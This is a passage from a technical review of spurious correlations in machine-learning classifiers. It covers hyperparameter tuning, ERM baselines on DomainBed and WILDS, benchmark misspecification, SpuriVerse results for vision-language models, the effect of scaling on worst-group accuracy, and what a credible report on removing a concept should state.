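- **Tuning on a held-out domain.** The analyst leaves out one training domain at a time, as when setting IRM's penalty. This helps against a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in an omitted domain.
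- **Tuning on test-like data.** The analyst uses labeled examples from the test domain or from every relevant group. This usually gives the best results, but those labels may not exist in practice.

Gourabathina and colleagues' results on CelebA show how much the criterion for choosing settings matters. They chose settings by accuracy on the worst class when they had no group labels, and by accuracy on the worst group when they did. CRT retrains the final classifier with balanced classes. MARLA, their own method, finds the directions in the representation along which an ERM network's low-confidence examples vary most and corrects the class scores only along those directions.

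| Method | Worst-group accuracy, tuned without group labels | Tuned with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| ERM | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| CRT | 69.6% | 70.4% |
| MARLA | 82.8% | 85.0% |

JTT ranks last in one column and second in the other. Its result with group labels comes from the original JTT paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap between its two results.

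Tuning on the test domain also leaks information about it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing each trained model on several domains, because settings chosen to suit one domain are less likely to suit them all. If labeled examples similar to the test data are available, ERM should use them too. Retraining only the final layer on them may be enough to solve the problem.

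### What DomainBed and WILDS found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven existing datasets with common rules for training and tuning. Their carefully tuned ERM baseline had higher average accuracy than the best published results, even when they picked the strongest competitor separately for each dataset.

WILDS, the benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, also appeared in 2021. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies suggest no specialised method consistently beats ERM on either collection.

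Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence that specialised methods beat ERM across standard benchmarks. They found that mislabeled training examples make ERM rely more on spurious correlations, and that specialised methods are less affected. The specialised methods therefore did better than ERM on synthetic data, but not reliably on real datasets. Qiao and Low suspect that ERM's reliance on spurious correlations causes fewer failures in practice.

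The newer and older comparisons agree better once we account for the kind of shift. In the clinical experiments from 2021, gains over ERM were significant only when the spurious correlation was extreme. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests that the kind of shift matters because the spurious signal in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds is strong and varies along a few dimensions, while the shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many. Even on Colored MNIST, more data can narrow IRM's lead over ERM. When the domains' colour links differed by 0.4, IRM led by 72% to 69% with 500 training examples and by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

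Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to specialised methods, but for rare groups within a dataset rather than new domains. Without group labels, MARLA had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all seven datasets, with gains from 0.9 points on the heart-patient records to 33.6 points on chest X-rays. Several other methods did worse than ERM on at least one dataset.

No single benchmark can settle which method is best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was deep feature reweighting, which was second-worst on NICO++. They propose measuring how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

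K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM model) ]

The reweighted model is the same network, trained with more weight on small groups. K is high if reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting did not help. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own data and rely on the benchmark with the most similar value. Computing K requires concept labels, and a dataset with one known concept may contain others.

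### When a benchmark does not test removal

A shortcut can still work better than the intended feature after a large domain shift. Suppose colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in the test domain of Colored MNIST. The link would be weaker than in the pooled training data, but a classifier that used only colour would still beat one that used only shape, which is right 75% of the time. The shape classifier would do better only if colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time.

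*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. Informally, the spurious correlations must change enough that using them lowers accuracy in the test domain. A benchmark is misspecified for this purpose if a classifier that uses every correlation in the training data still does well in the test domain.

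An easy check on a benchmark is to train many models and plot each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy in the new domain. If the points lie close to a rising line, the benchmark shows "accuracy on the line", and whatever improves accuracy on familiar data also tends to improve OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that this pattern disappears when their conditions hold. They audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found the pattern in most of them. ERM's success on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

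*Spawrious* (2023) similarly objects that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets were not designed around spurious correlations. The satellite test images in WILDS come from later years than the training images, but they do not reverse the correlations found in training.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work, recommends preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, not averaging results across datasets, and choosing models based on tests that reflect their intended use. Natural events such as a pandemic can provide suitable test data because they change many correlations at once.

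Even a dataset that shows accuracy on the line may contain a useful test. In their work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of test examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They used separate models to check that the pattern held.

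On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and OOD accuracy was 0.86 for the full test set but −0.60 for a subset containing 77% of it. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. Subsets with a negative correlation made up about half of one set of online comments and a quarter of one set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of the sketches in PACS.

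These subsets are good places to look for a shortcut, but the analyst still has to find out what the selected examples have in common. OODSelect chooses examples because they produce a negative correlation, and a spurious concept is only one possible cause. A hospital that labels borderline cases differently could produce the same pattern.

### Do large pretrained models remove the need?

Large models are trained on far more varied data than Waterbirds contains, and that data might include enough counterexamples to keep them from relying on common shortcuts. Yang and colleagues tested this with SpuriVerse, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images for vision-language models.

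The researchers began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human annotators picked out 194 errors that a spurious feature seemed to explain. For each, Stable Diffusion generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. The researchers kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The final benchmark contains 124 different spurious correlations.

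| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models in the study did worse than guessing on the original images, with a best score of 37.9%. But the selection process exaggerates the problem, because it kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Some results also pass the filter by chance. If every answer were a coin toss, a model would show a 30-point drop between two sets of ten images about 13% of the time.

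Asking the models to describe possible spurious features before answering helped, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning helped more. Training Llama 3.2 11B on generated images with misleading features raised its accuracy on types of spurious correlation not seen in that training from 41.6% to 80.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%. Mixing ordinary questions into the training gave 71.2% on the unseen types and 64.7% on ordinary questions.

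Yang and colleagues take this trade-off as a sign that the models need shortcuts to do well. The fine-tuned model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong in SpuriVerse but usually right elsewhere. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tests whether model size itself helps reduce bias. It covers 194 open CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, which matched images to text descriptions without further training. CelebA has one spurious concept, while UrbanCars has two: the background and an accompanying object. For example, a city car might appear on a country road next to a cow.

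The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that larger always goes with better and 0 means no relation.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model's accuracy was 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 improvements and 13 declines, so they show that increasing size is an unreliable way to raise worst-group accuracy, not that it is harmful.

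ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. Model size was more closely related to accuracy when the background and object both matched the car (0.52) than when both were misleading (0.16), so larger models may be better mainly at using context.

Sarridis and colleagues recommend carefully filtered training data. Models trained on one filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages also cover different kinds of network. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of another collection, at the same scale of 1 billion, both averaged 62.0%. Filtering can help, but its effect seems to depend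 on the method.

Pretraining also complicates the tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale datasets cover so many domains that a supposedly unseen one may already be in the training data. A model that does well on sketches, for example, may have seen many sketches during pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) asks whether recent benchmark gains come from better fine-tuning methods or better pretrained networks. A fair comparison of removal methods therefore has to start every method from the same pretrained network.

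### What a credible report should state

A report that a classifier has stopped using a concept should state:

- which concept the analyst tried to remove, why it is spurious for this task, and how the examples got their concept labels
- how much the concept's link to the label varied between the training domains, for example as measured by the diversity diagnostic
- the accuracy and number of test examples for every group, before and after removal, with the variation between training runs
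- the accuracy with the link intact, absent and reversed
- how predictions for each class changed when only the concept changed, compared with a control edit
- which data the analyst used to choose the settings, and whether ERM had the same data and as much tuning
- which pretrained network the classifier started from, and whether its training data may have included the test domain
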